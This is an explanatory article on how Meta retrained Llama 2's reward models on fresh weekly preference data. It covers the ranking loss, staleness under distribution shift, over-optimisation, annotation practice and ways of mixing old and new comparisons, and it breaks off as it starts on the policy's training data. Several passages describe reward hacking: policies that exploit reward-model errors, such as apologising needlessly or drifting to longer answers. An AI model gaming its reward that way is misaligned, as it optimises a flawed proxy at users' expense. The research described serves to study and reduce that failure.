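# How Meta kept the Llama 2 reward models up to date: a case study in retraining on fresh preference data

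## What a reward model does and why it can go out of date

Llama 2-Chat is a family of conversational language models that Meta released in July 2023. The released models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Meta also trained a version with 34 billion parameters but delayed its release because there wasn't enough time to test it for unsafe behaviour.

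*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes three stages of training. In pretraining, the network learned to predict the next fragment of text, using 2 trillion fragments of publicly available material. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate good answers, including 27,540 examples that Meta commissioned. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compared pairs of answers, a separate model learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and the chat model then trained to produce answers that the separate model scored highly. Meta repeated this process several times and numbered the resulting chat models RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

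The reward model is a separate model that stands in for human judges, because no workforce could read every answer that training generates. Meta built two, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and trained them on human comparisons that arrived in weekly batches. Meta kept collecting comparisons because, it said, a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless its training data include answers from the latest chat model. Touvron and colleagues did not quantify the drop, and Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the need for such data "not well documented". The reasoning for using such data is older than Llama 2, though, and mostly follows from how a reward model learns.

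### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is the preference comparison: one prompt, two answers, and a human judgement of which answer is better. The reward model takes the prompt and a single answer and returns one number. Nobody tells it what that number should be. Training asks only that the answer people chose should get a higher number than the answer they rejected, and it does so by minimising this ranking loss:

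loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result estimates the probability that a person prefers the first answer. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the odds of a win.

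If two answers get the same score, the implied preference for the one the human chose is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the implied preference rises to about 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. At three points higher, the preference is 95% and the loss is 0.05. If the chosen answer scores one point lower, the preference is only 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. A pair ranked wrongly by one point affects the scores nearly three times as much as a pair ranked correctly by one point.

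This formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning on its own. The loss also doesn't constrain the scores of answers unlike any in the training data. The network still returns a score for such an answer, but it's impossible to tell from the score alone that the answer is unlike the training data.

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training in which it scores the human-preferred answer higher. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% is out of reach wherever people disagree with each other. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports tests of reward models on summaries of news articles. The larger model matched the labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as the labellers matched each other (66.9%).

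### From scores to a new chat model

In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the chat model, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Training against a reward model shifts those probabilities towards answers with high scores. Meta used two methods to do this.

Rejection sampling is the simpler method. The policy produces several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy then trains on the top scorer as though a person had written it. Researchers often study best-of-n sampling, which returns the top answer without training on it. Meta used rejection sampling alone until RLHF-V4 and then added Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. In PPO, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes answers that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely.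 PPO limits the size of each update, but the next answers come from the updated policy, so small updates can add up to a large change in the policy.

A KL penalty limits the length of the journey. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The policy then trains on

reward = score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where the reference is normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets how much each unit of movement costs. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those in the reward model's training data. The second reason already concedes that the scores are trustworthy only in a neighbourhood.

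### How a reward model goes stale

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe how a reward model goes out of date in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare pairs of answers from a fine-tuned policy, and the reward model learns from those comparisons. Its scores on further answers from the same policy are about as good as the data and the size of the network allow. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, and its answers change too. For example, they tend to get longer, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) notes. The reward model has not changed, but it now has to score answers of a kind that was rare or absent in its training data. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. A reward model is stale if it has not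 been trained on answers from the policy it now scores.

More comparisons from the old policy would not fix this, as a short argument from Ackermann and colleagues shows. A reward model of limited size cannot match human preferences everywhere, so training leaves errors where they add least to the loss, on answers the old policy seldom gives. Let θ° be the model settings that minimize the loss on the old policy's answers, and θ* the settings that minimize it on the new policy's answers. Even an unlimited supply of old comparisons leads only to θ°, which can never have a lower loss on the new answers than θ*, because θ* is the minimum there.

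The argument proves that a gap can persist, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is. The gap must sometimes be small, because a shift in the text does not automatically make the scores unreliable. The reward model that nearly matched human agreement on news summaries was trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries.

The shift that reinforcement learning causes is worse than most because it pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model scores highly. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training favors both. In the simplest case, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the score is true quality plus independent random error, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average, but training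 rewards the policy for the full two points.

Reward model errors do more harm when they follow a pattern, because the policy can learn it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Training against it rewards the policy for apologising, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Similarly, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep favouring longer answers even at lengths where they are no longer better. Gao and colleagues report that their other experiments had a real problem with very long answers where short ones would have been better.

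Researchers first saw all this in video games. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of a run. In Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new player from scratch. The predicted score rose while the actual game score plummeted. So a reward model is up to date only for a particular policy, and one that worked until the end of one player's training may still fail when used to train another.

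A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers the reward model was trained on, but it also limits how much the policy can improve. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping training early, since true quality at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. To move the policy further and still trust the reward model's scores, a developer needs comparisons of the newer policy's answers. Retraining the reward model on these comparisons is a refresh. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) listed periodic retraining of the reward model as a step in its procedure before Meta used it for Llama 2.

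### Unfamiliar answers, over-optimisation and faulty labels

Staleness is easy to confuse with other reward model problems because several of them have the same symptom, which is that the model gives high scores to responses that don't impress people. These problems have different causes, and retraining on fresh preference data helps with some more than others.

A reward model is less accurate on unfamiliar answers. It ranks some pairs in the wrong order because its training data held too few like them. This can happen even if nobody has trained a policy against the reward model, since new fine-tuning data can change a chat model's style and users can start asking different questions. Developers can detect it by having people compare answers from the current policy and counting how often the reward model agrees with them. Retraining the reward model on fresh preference data addresses this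 problem directly.

Over-optimisation occurs when training a policy keeps raising its reward-model score while real quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues measured it by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model and treating its judgements as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained policies against the smaller models. Gold scores rose at first and later declined. Random error alone cannot explain the decline, because when quality and error are normally distributed, true quality lags behind the score but keeps rising with it. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the decline to answers outside the training data, where over-optimisation and unfamiliarity overlap. In their analysis, repeatedly refreshing the reward model does not change the separate part of over-optimisation that comes from selecting on random error.

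Over-optimisation can also limit improvement when the model writing the answers never changes. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used one fixed model to generate every answer for training and testing. They trained reward models of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. In their theory, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence, so raising K above log M brings no further gain.

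Taken at face value, the formula also predicts that 500 times as many comparisons would make the gain only about 40% larger. The measured peaks fitted the predicted curve closely, although for the smallest reward model a plain log M curve did nearly as well. A gold model supplied the labels here too, and no policy was trained, so the result is a better guide to the shape of the limit than to how much data a real project would need.

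Human labels can also be faulty. Some faults are random mistakes, which largely average out with enough data. Christiano and colleagues allowed for these by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change 33.6% of their labels, and quality still improved with more data in much the same way. Biases that raters share do not average out, and Lambert lists several common ones: preferences for long answers, for flattery, and for whichever answer has the better opening. Raters may also consistently want something different from what the developer wants. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project whose summaries pleased the labellers but seemed fairly poor to the researchers. In response, they trained their own labellers closely and reached 77% agreement between labellers and researchers, compared with 73% among the researchers.

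Some disagreements reflect different preferences rather than mistakes. One reader wants a short answer and another a complete one, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a single score is a crude way to handle such trade-offs. Meta's raters differed considerably when they judged the helpfulness of finished models, with agreement between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

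Retraining on new comparisons does not correct a bias that the raters share, because the new comparisons contain it too. The held-out comparisons used to measure accuracy also contain it, so if raters favour long answers, a reward model that favours long answers will test well every week. The gold-model experiments cannot reveal the problem, because they treat the gold model's judgments as correct by definition. To find the bias, someone has to check the raters' labels against what the developer meant to ask for.

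## Collecting new comparisons from the latest chat model

Meta got the new labels from annotators hired through outside companies, who had to pass four tests before they could work on its data. In one test, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions that Meta's own team had already judged, and they passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26. The reward models therefore learned from people whom Meta had picked partly for agreeing with its team.

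### Making one comparison

The annotator wrote a prompt, then chose between two answers to it using criteria that Meta supplied. Touvron and colleagues preferred this two-way choice to other schemes mainly because it let them collect the widest variety of prompts.

Comparisons also saved time. Thomas Scialom, who was responsible for the annotation budget, explained in Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023) that people can compare two answers much faster than they can write a good one. He had first leaned towards buying 100,000 more written answers and only a few comparisons, but he told the podcast Latent Space that within weeks the model was already writing better answers than the annotators. Comparisons stayed useful after written examples had stopped helping, because someone who can't write a good haiku can still say which of two is better. Lambert's newsletter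 post *Llama 2 follow-up*, published on Interconnects, puts the cost of the comparisons at about $8 million, or a little under $6 each.

The two answers came from different variants of the chat model. Meta also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At a low temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time. An annotator would have no real basis for choosing between two near-copies, and the reward model would learn very little from the choice. Using different variants and temperatures makes the answers more likely to differ in a way worth judging.

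Lambert calls comparisons like these on-policy, using the term more loosely than is standard in reinforcement learning. There, on-policy data come from the exact version of the policy that the next update will change. For preference data, it's enough that the answers come from the current family of models. Llama 2 fits the looser sense because Meta collected its comparisons before each round of tuning, so even a newly refreshed reward model was fully up to date only at the beginning of the round.

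The same person wrote each prompt and judged the answers. Lambert lists whether one person should do both as an open question, because people may favour answers that agree with opinions they put into the prompt. But splitting the two jobs would have made long conversations hard to collect, since someone has to read each answer and reply straight away. Meta's conversations averaged 3.9 turns.

After choosing, the annotator rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". The scale had no option for a tie, so an annotator who saw no difference still had to pick a winner. The lowest rating therefore covers both weak preferences and guesses.

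Such labels can be unstable. In an experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. When they had first rated an answer slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%). The sample is small, and the answers involved a model's memory of its user, which Meta was not studying. But Meta's lowest rating meant a smaller preference than "slightly better", so its labels at that level were probably no more consistent.

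Asking several people about each pair reduces this noise. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, three to five annotators judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed best. They too paired answers from different models, but used 17 models that were popular at the time. A developer can't use such a dataset to find out what people think of its own latest chat model.

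### Safety comparisons

Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately because the two can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb might help the person who asked for them, but they are unsafe. For the safety comparisons, annotators wrote prompts designed to draw out a bad answer. Meta gave them topics, including theft, self-harm and unqualified medical advice, and tactics, including false premises, deliberate misspellings and role play. The annotators then chose the safest answer according to Meta's guidelines.

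The safety data also include a label for whether each answer was safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons, only the chosen answer was safe. Both answers were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%. About 44% of all the answers were therefore unsafe, which reflects the prompts more than the chat model's behavior in ordinary use.

Only 18% of the safety comparisons directly contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. Where both answers were unsafe, the annotator picked the less bad one, and the ranking loss treats it like any other preferred answer. A reward model trained on choices alone could not learn that both answers were unacceptable. The safety label provides that information, and Meta used it when training the safety reward model.

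Meta left out comparisons in which an annotator chose an unsafe answer over a safe one. Touvron and colleagues say they believed that people would also prefer the safer answer. Annotators had been told to pick the safest answer, so when they chose an unsafe one, they had probably either made a mistake or found the safe answer so unhelpful that they ignored the instructions. In both cases, the ranking loss would have trained the safety reward model to score the unsafe answer higher, which is the opposite of its purpose. But leaving these comparisons out also removed any examples of people rejecting a safe answer for an unsafe one because the safe one was useless, such as a needless refusal, so Meta had to rely on its helpfulness data to discourage useless answers.

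### Fourteen weekly batches

Touvron and colleagues published the size of every batch, shown in the table below. The last three columns are averages. A token is a fragment of text that a language model reads and writes, and an example is a whole conversation up to and including one of the two answers.

| Batch | Comparisons | Running share of final total | Turns per conversation | Tokens per example | Tokens per answer |
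|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 0.4% | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 1.6% | 4.0 | 555 | 171 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 3.7% | 3.9 | 603 | 196 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 6.3% | 3.9 | 653 | 183 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 9.8% | 3.7 | 604 | 163 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 13.8% | 4.1 | 655 | 198 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 19.8% | 3.9 | 662 | 210 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 26.5% | 3.6 | 670 | 212 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 35.5% | 3.6 | 675 | 215 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 45.1% | 3.7 | 724 | 230 |
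| 11 | 136,868 | 54.8% | 3.8 | 812 | 251 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 67.5% | 3.9 | 817 | 251 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 82.4% | 4.2 | 906 | 256 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 100% | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |
| Total | 1,418,091 | | 3.9 | 799 | 234 |

The batches grew because Meta kept adding annotators and the annotators got faster with practice. A slow start is normal in preference data collection. Lambert describes contracts in which vendors deliver data weekly, and teams expect to throw away more of the early data because both sides spend the first weeks settling what they want. Meta's first three batches hold less than 4% of the comparisons, so mistakes in them would have done little harm.

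Because the batches grew, pooling all the comparisons without reweighting them would give a mixture that leans towards recent chat models. The first seven of the 14 batches hold about 20% of the comparisons, while the last three hold about 45% and the last one alone about 18%. If all the batches had been the same size, the last three would hold 21% and the last one 7%. In each of the last four weeks, the newest batch made up 18% or 19% of all the comparisons collected up to then, a share that would have kept shrinking if the batches had stayed the same size.

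A new batch probably didn't always mean a new chat model, since Meta numbered only five RLHF versions over the whole project.

The average example nearly doubled in length, from 547 tokens to 1,008. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to deliberately collecting more multi-turn conversations. The average did rise from 3.6 turns to 4.3 in the later batches, but the first batch already averaged 4.4, so extra turns can't explain the whole increase. Answers also became 63% longer, and each example includes the earlier answers in its conversation.

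A reward model trained on the first two batches would have learned from answers of about 170 tokens, but by the last batch it would have had to score answers about 50% longer. This is a distribution shift, although the published averages don't show how much of it came from changes in the chat model and how much from changes in what people asked.

### Closer answers and harder prompts

The ratings also changed over the 14 weeks. A chart of the four levels by batch shows a sharp rise in the share of comparisons rated negligibly better or unsure, and a fall in the share rated significantly better. Touvron and colleagues explain that as the chat model improved, annotators more often had to choose between two equally good answers.

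That is plausible, but the rating measures only how far apart two answers are. Two equally bad answers would also be nearly tied, as would answers from two good models that had come to write alike. Interconnects interprets the same chart as a sign that the model was converging. Meta's separate tests of successive versions against ChatGPT are better evidence of improvement. Whatever the cause, a typical late comparison gave less information about what people prefer than a typical early one, and near ties also lower the accuracy that a reward model can reach.

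Meta asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and then move on to more complex ones that would teach the chat model new skills. For the helpfulness data, Touvron and colleagues plotted the median and maximum reward model scores of answers to each new batch's prompts. Both scores fell over time, which they take as a sign that later prompts were harder on average.

The instructions to annotators are more direct evidence than the falling scores that the prompts got harder. The ranking loss only compares two answers to the same prompt, so it gives the reward model no direct reason to score answers to easy prompts higher than answers to hard ones. Still, Meta found that the scores rose with people's ratings of individual answers, so the chart probably reflects something real.

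Scialom told Latent Space that Meta collected no annotations for code, reasoning or multilingual ability while working on Llama 2. Weekly retraining keeps a reward model up to date only on the kinds of prompts that annotators write, so a question about code could still be unlike anything in the training data, however recent that data was.

The chat model, the prompts and the pool of annotators all changed between the first batch and the last. Meta also revised the safety guidelines as it identified new risks. The balance of helpfulness and safety comparisons may have changed too, but Meta published only combined totals for each batch, which don't show whether it did.

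This makes it hard to learn much from comparing batches. Suppose a reward model trained on the first six batches ranked 65% of pairs correctly in batch 7 and 60% in batch 14. The drop could mean that the reward model had gone stale, but also that the prompts were harder, more pairs were near ties, or new annotators applied the criteria differently.

Testing an older and a refreshed reward model on the same batch removes some of this uncertainty, because the prompts and labels are the same for both. But the refreshed model has also trained on the newer prompts and the newer annotators' choices, so it may do better for reasons unrelated to the chat model. To isolate the chat model's effect, a developer could have every new version answer a fixed set of prompts and ask the same annotators to judge the answers.

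### The new model against the old one

When Meta finished a new chat model, it kept the previous one for the next round of annotation. Scialom told Latent Space that for each prompt, one answer came from the old model and the other from the new one. Annotators already had to choose between two answers, so Meta only needed to record which model wrote each answer to calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people chose the new model's answer. Touvron and colleagues say this comparison came "for free", and they used it as a last check that the new model was no worse than the one before.

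The check used prompts that annotators had just written, so neither model had trained on them. It also used very large samples. A win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points with 1,000 independent comparisons, and about 0.3 points with 100,000. Real margins are wider, because one annotator supplies many comparisons and several can come from the same conversation. Still, the later batches each held well over 100,000 comparisons, while Meta's main human evaluation of helpfulness used only about 4,000 prompts.

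Annotators couldn't declare a tie, so their guesses count as wins for one model or the other and pull the win rate towards 50%. If 40% of choices are guesses and people prefer the new model in 60% of the rest, its win rate is 56%. As near ties became more common, the same real preference would have produced a smaller lead. Counting only the pairs where the ratings show a clear preference would give a better idea of how large that preference is.

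A win rate also shows only how the new model compares with the last one. A new model can win overall and still be worse at a particular skill. It can also win by exploiting a bias that the annotators share. A preference for long answers is an obvious possibility, because the answers kept getting longer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers 15 versions of a conversational model produced between January 2024 and April 2025, reports both human win rates and how much real users engaged with different versions in controlled online tests. Engagement has its own problems as a measure of quality, but it doesn't depend on the same annotators.

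Pairing the two models also helps the reward model. Training moves the policy from the old model's way of answering towards the new one's, so the reward model has to predict correctly which one people prefer. If both answers always came from the same version, no comparison would directly test that preference. However, pairing means that only half the answers come from the newest model.

Meta kept most of this protocol for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) again describes two models answering each prompt, four levels of preference, and prompts that became more complex as the chat model improved. Annotators could now also edit the answer they had chosen, which gave some prompts three ranked answers instead of two. Scialom told Latent Space that this helps when both answers are bad, as can happen with code. Choosing the less bad answer shows the model which mistake to avoid, but the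 edited version gives it a correct answer to learn from.

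## Combining old and new data

Meta kept all its older comparisons whenever a new weekly batch arrived. The older ones recorded what people thought of answers from chat models that Meta had since replaced, but Meta had already paid for them, and some of what a reward model can learn from them stays true whichever model wrote the answers. For example, people usually prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. Meta also kept about 1.5 million comparisons that other organisations had published, none of which included an answer from Llama 2-Chat.

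### Meta's two recipes

Touvron and colleagues report choosing the final mixtures after extensive experiments. The helpfulness reward model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus "equal parts of the remaining data" sampled uniformly from Meta's safety comparisons and the open-source datasets. The safety reward model trained on a mixture that was 90% safety data, consisting of all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic Harmless, a set of 43,966 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The other 10% was helpfulness comparisons from Meta and open-source datasets.

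The wording of the helpfulness recipe is ambiguous. Suppose Meta had 800,000 helpfulness comparisons, 400,000 safety comparisons and 1,600,000 open-source comparisons (these are invented round numbers). The most natural reading is that Meta matched its helpfulness data with an equal amount of other data, so it added 800,000 comparisons. If it drew them at random from the other two sources pooled together, it would get about 160,000 safety comparisons and 640,000 open-source ones, and safety comparisons would make up 10% of the mixture. If it took the same number from each source, it would get 400,000 of each, and safety comparisons would make up 25%. "Equal parts" could also describe only the balance between safety and open-source data, in which case the recipe doesn't specify the total.

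"Uniformly" could also mean either that every comparison had the same chance of selection or that every dataset did. StackExchange, a collection of questions and answers from online forums, supplies 1,038,480 of the open-source comparisons (about 69%), so it would dominate the open-source part only under the first reading.

The safety recipe is clearer. With the same invented numbers and 50,000 comparisons from Anthropic, the safety data would total 450,000 comparisons. Safety data makes up 90% of the mixture, so Meta would add 50,000 helpfulness comparisons. Even if all of these came from Meta's own data, which the recipe doesn't specify, the safety model would be trained on only one in 16 of Meta's helpfulness comparisons.

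Meta found that the 10% of helpfulness data in the safety reward model's training mix was especially useful for ranking pairs in which both answers were safe. People may well choose the more helpful answer when neither is dangerous, which could explain the benefit. Such pairs made up 47% of the safety comparisons, so the benefit could have been substantial, but Meta didn't publish accuracy figures with and without the helpfulness data.

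Meta trained the helpfulness reward model on all its helpfulness comparisons and the safety reward model on all its safety comparisons. Touvron and colleagues report no weighting by age for either model, so each batch counted in proportion to its size. Because the batches grew over time, the combined data favoured responses from recent chat models. A project with an annotation team of fixed size would have to favour recent data deliberately to get the same effect.

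The added data also diluted the newest batch. In the invented example, Meta's comparisons make up 60% or 75% of the helpfulness mixture, depending on the reading. The last weekly batch held about 18% of Meta's comparisons, so it would make up 11% to 13% of the helpfulness model's training data.

### Why Meta kept the open-source data

Meta first used open-source comparisons because its own first weekly batch was far too small to train a good reward model. The public datasets made up for the shortage while annotators produced more comparisons. By the end, Meta had over 1.4 million comparisons of its own and no longer needed public data for that purpose.

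Meta had a reasonable case for dropping the public data at that point. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's job was to learn what people prefer among Llama 2-Chat's answers, not just any model's. Much of the public data looks quite different from those answers. In OpenAI's summarisation dataset, the average answer is 35 tokens long, compared with 234 in Meta's data. Of the seven public datasets, only Anthropic's two contain conversations of more than one turn.

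Meta gives two reasons for keeping the public comparisons anyway. First, its experiments showed no negative transfer, which means that training on these comparisons didn't make the reward models worse at judging Llama 2-Chat's answers. Meta published no figures for this result, and it shows only that the data did no visible harm. Second, the data might help the reward models generalise and might prevent reward hacking, where the policy exploits weaknesses in the reward model to get high scores for poor answers. Meta reports no test of either benefit.

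The idea is plausible because Gao and colleagues blamed most over-optimisation on answers outside the reward model's training data, and a broader training set leaves fewer such answers. To test it, a developer could train one reward model with the public data and one without, train a policy against each, and ask people which policy gives better answers. The developer couldn't settle the question by measuring accuracy on held-out comparisons, because those comparisons don't include the strange answers that a policy finds when it trains hard against a reward model.

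Keeping the public data made one of Meta's checks slightly less independent. Meta trained a separate, more general reward model on open-source comparisons and used it to check whether the main reward models' scores were drifting away from human preferences. But the main models were also trained on open-source comparisons. If the public datasets shared a flaw, such as a bias toward confident-sounding answers, the main models and the general one could all have inherited it.

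### Newest batch, sample or everything

A developer with several batches of preference data can train the next reward model on the newest batch alone, on a fixed-size sample from all the batches, or on everything. Training on only the newest batch takes little compute and keeps the training data close to the current policy. A fixed-size sample takes the same amount of compute each round and also covers older policies. Training on everything discards no data, but takes more compute every round.

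Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared all three. They used small models so they could repeat the whole process many times. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million, with some runs repeated at 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers, much like the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

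In each round, the current policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the 7-billion-parameter model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these comparisons, always starting from the same initial network, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen prompts with both the small reward model and the gold model. They ran four rounds and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

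By the fourth round, the reward model could be trained on the 1,000 comparisons in the newest batch, a sample of 1,000 from all four batches, or all 4,000.

Training on all the data worked best. Its gold score was most clearly ahead when the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point, at a KL divergence of about 50 to 200 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The sample came second, slightly ahead of the newest batch alone. The second round had produced the same ranking.

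All three approaches did much better than a single round of training. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy collapsed and its gold score became negative, while the fourth-round policies kept positive scores whichever data their reward models had used. In this experiment, collecting new comparisons mattered more than how the researchers combined them with old ones.

The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also tried to make the sample more efficient by including each prompt exactly once, but this helped only a little.

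#### What the comparison can and can't separate

Training on all the comparisons meant using four times as much data in the last round, so the better result could come from the quantity of data rather than anything special about old comparisons. Wolf and colleagues link the result to earlier evidence that larger training sets reduce over-optimisation. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed a run with 4,000 comparisons from the latest policy alone.

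The sample and the newest batch provide a fairer test of old data because both contain 1,000 comparisons. Replacing about three-quarters of the new comparisons with old ones did no harm and may have helped. But the difference was small, and Wolf and colleagues used only four seeds for the newest-batch configuration, fewer than for the others, because they ran short of computing power.

For a developer who already has the old comparisons, these results suggest keeping them. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data's age from the effect of its quantity, but that hardly matters for this decision. It matters more when deciding how many new comparisons to buy, since the experiment doesn't show how many old comparisons it takes to replace a new one.

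It's also unclear how well the result carries over to Llama 2. Wolf's reward models had only 1,000 comparisons a round, so almost any additional data might have helped. Meta's last batch alone had about 250 times as many comparisons. A reward model with that much fresh data has less to gain from old data, although Touvron and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended.

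The simulated labels probably also make old data look more useful than it is. The gold model applied the same standard in every round, so an old label could never contradict a new one. Meta's standard changed because the company revised its safety guidelines and kept adding annotators. If a guideline changed in week eight, some comparisons from week three could teach the reward model to prefer answers that Meta now considered unsafe. Adding more of these comparisons wouldn't help, and a developer would have to relabel or remove them.

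*CharacterFlywheel* offers some evidence from human labels. Each of its reward models trained on all the data collected by then, and the newer ones kept their accuracy on old batches. The paper attributes this to deliberately keeping the annotation guidelines as consistent as possible. That is plausible, but the project didn't test changing guidelines for comparison.

#### Keeping old models instead of old data

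Keeping the old reward models is another way to preserve what was learned in earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of combining all the reward models so far: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their parameters into a single network. With the 70-million-parameter models, none of these clearly beat using the latest reward model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score had both come close to the results of training on all the data by the fourth round. But both methods need every old reward model to score every answer, which adds computation to policy training.

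They also tested where the policy should start each round. Restarting from the supervised model, before any reinforcement learning, was the safest choice. A policy that continued from where it had stopped over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A policy that used the same kind of sampled data but restarted each time improved in every round. Starting from a point between the old and new policies gave steady progress on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly still didn't recover.

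Updating the reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that an earlier reward model has damaged. Restarting policy training avoids this problem but repeats work. Meta also restarted, training each new RLHF version from the base model.

### How much old data to replay

A developer can train mostly on new data and mix in a set share of old data, as a compromise between using only the newest batch and using everything. Machine learning researchers call this replay. It is most useful when training continues from an existing network, because a network that trains only on new examples tends to lose some of what it learned from earlier ones.

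*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As the policy improved, the researchers generated new training data from its answers and continued training the old reward model, with a replay mechanism that "incorporates 10% of historical data". They labeled the data by checking whether answers were correct, which cost far less than Meta's human comparisons. They ran two rounds, and most of the improvement came in the first. They don't report trying any share other than 10%, so their results don't show whether that share works best.

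The phrase is also ambiguous. It could mean that old data made up 10% of the mixture or that the mixture included 10% of all the old data. In the last week of Llama 2's data collection, about 28,000 old comparisons would be added to the 249,356 new ones under the first reading, and about 117,000 under the second.

A more explicit rule comes from *ESI* (2026), which describes a system for training robots over repeated rounds of data collection. It applies to the policy's training data, not to a reward model's, but the arithmetic would be the same:

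q₁ = μ₁, and qᵣ = 0.6 μᵣ + 0.4 qᵣ₋₁ for every later round

The training mixture after round r, qᵣ, gives 60% of the weight to that round's data, μᵣ, and 40% to the previous mixture, qᵣ₋₁. Each new round therefore cuts the weight of every older round by 60%, but never to zero. After several rounds, the newest data have 60% of the weight, the round before has 24%, and the one before that has 9.6%.

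The table below shows these rules applied to Llama 2's 14 batches, with helpfulness and safety comparisons pooled and open-source data excluded. The figures are rounded.

| Rule | Batch 14 | Batches 8–13 | Batches 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Old data as 10% of the mixture | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Newest batch plus a tenth of all old data | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| 60% new, as in *ESI* | 60% | 40% | 0.2% |
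| Everything, unweighted | 18% | 63% | 20% |
| Same number from every batch | 7% | 43% | 50% |

Taking the same number of comparisons from every batch would have worked poorly for Llama 2. Half the mixture would have come from the first seven weeks, when the chat model was at its weakest. The first batch held only 5,561 comparisons, so Meta could have used fewer than 78,000, about 5% of what it had collected, without repeating any. The method made more sense for Wolf and colleagues, whose batches were all the same size.

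Meta gave the newest batch much less weight than either replay rule would have. This was not necessarily a mistake, because a reward model retrained from scratch on all the data is trained on every new comparison, whatever the proportions. Giving the new batch more weight would have meant dropping old comparisons or repeating new ones. Repeating them risked over-fitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Meta found that this could happen when it trained for more than one pass over the data.

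### Old and new answers in the policy's training

The mixing described so far applies to the comparisons used to train the reward model. The policy has its own training data, and Meta initially used only recent data for it, which caused a problem that Meta had to correct.

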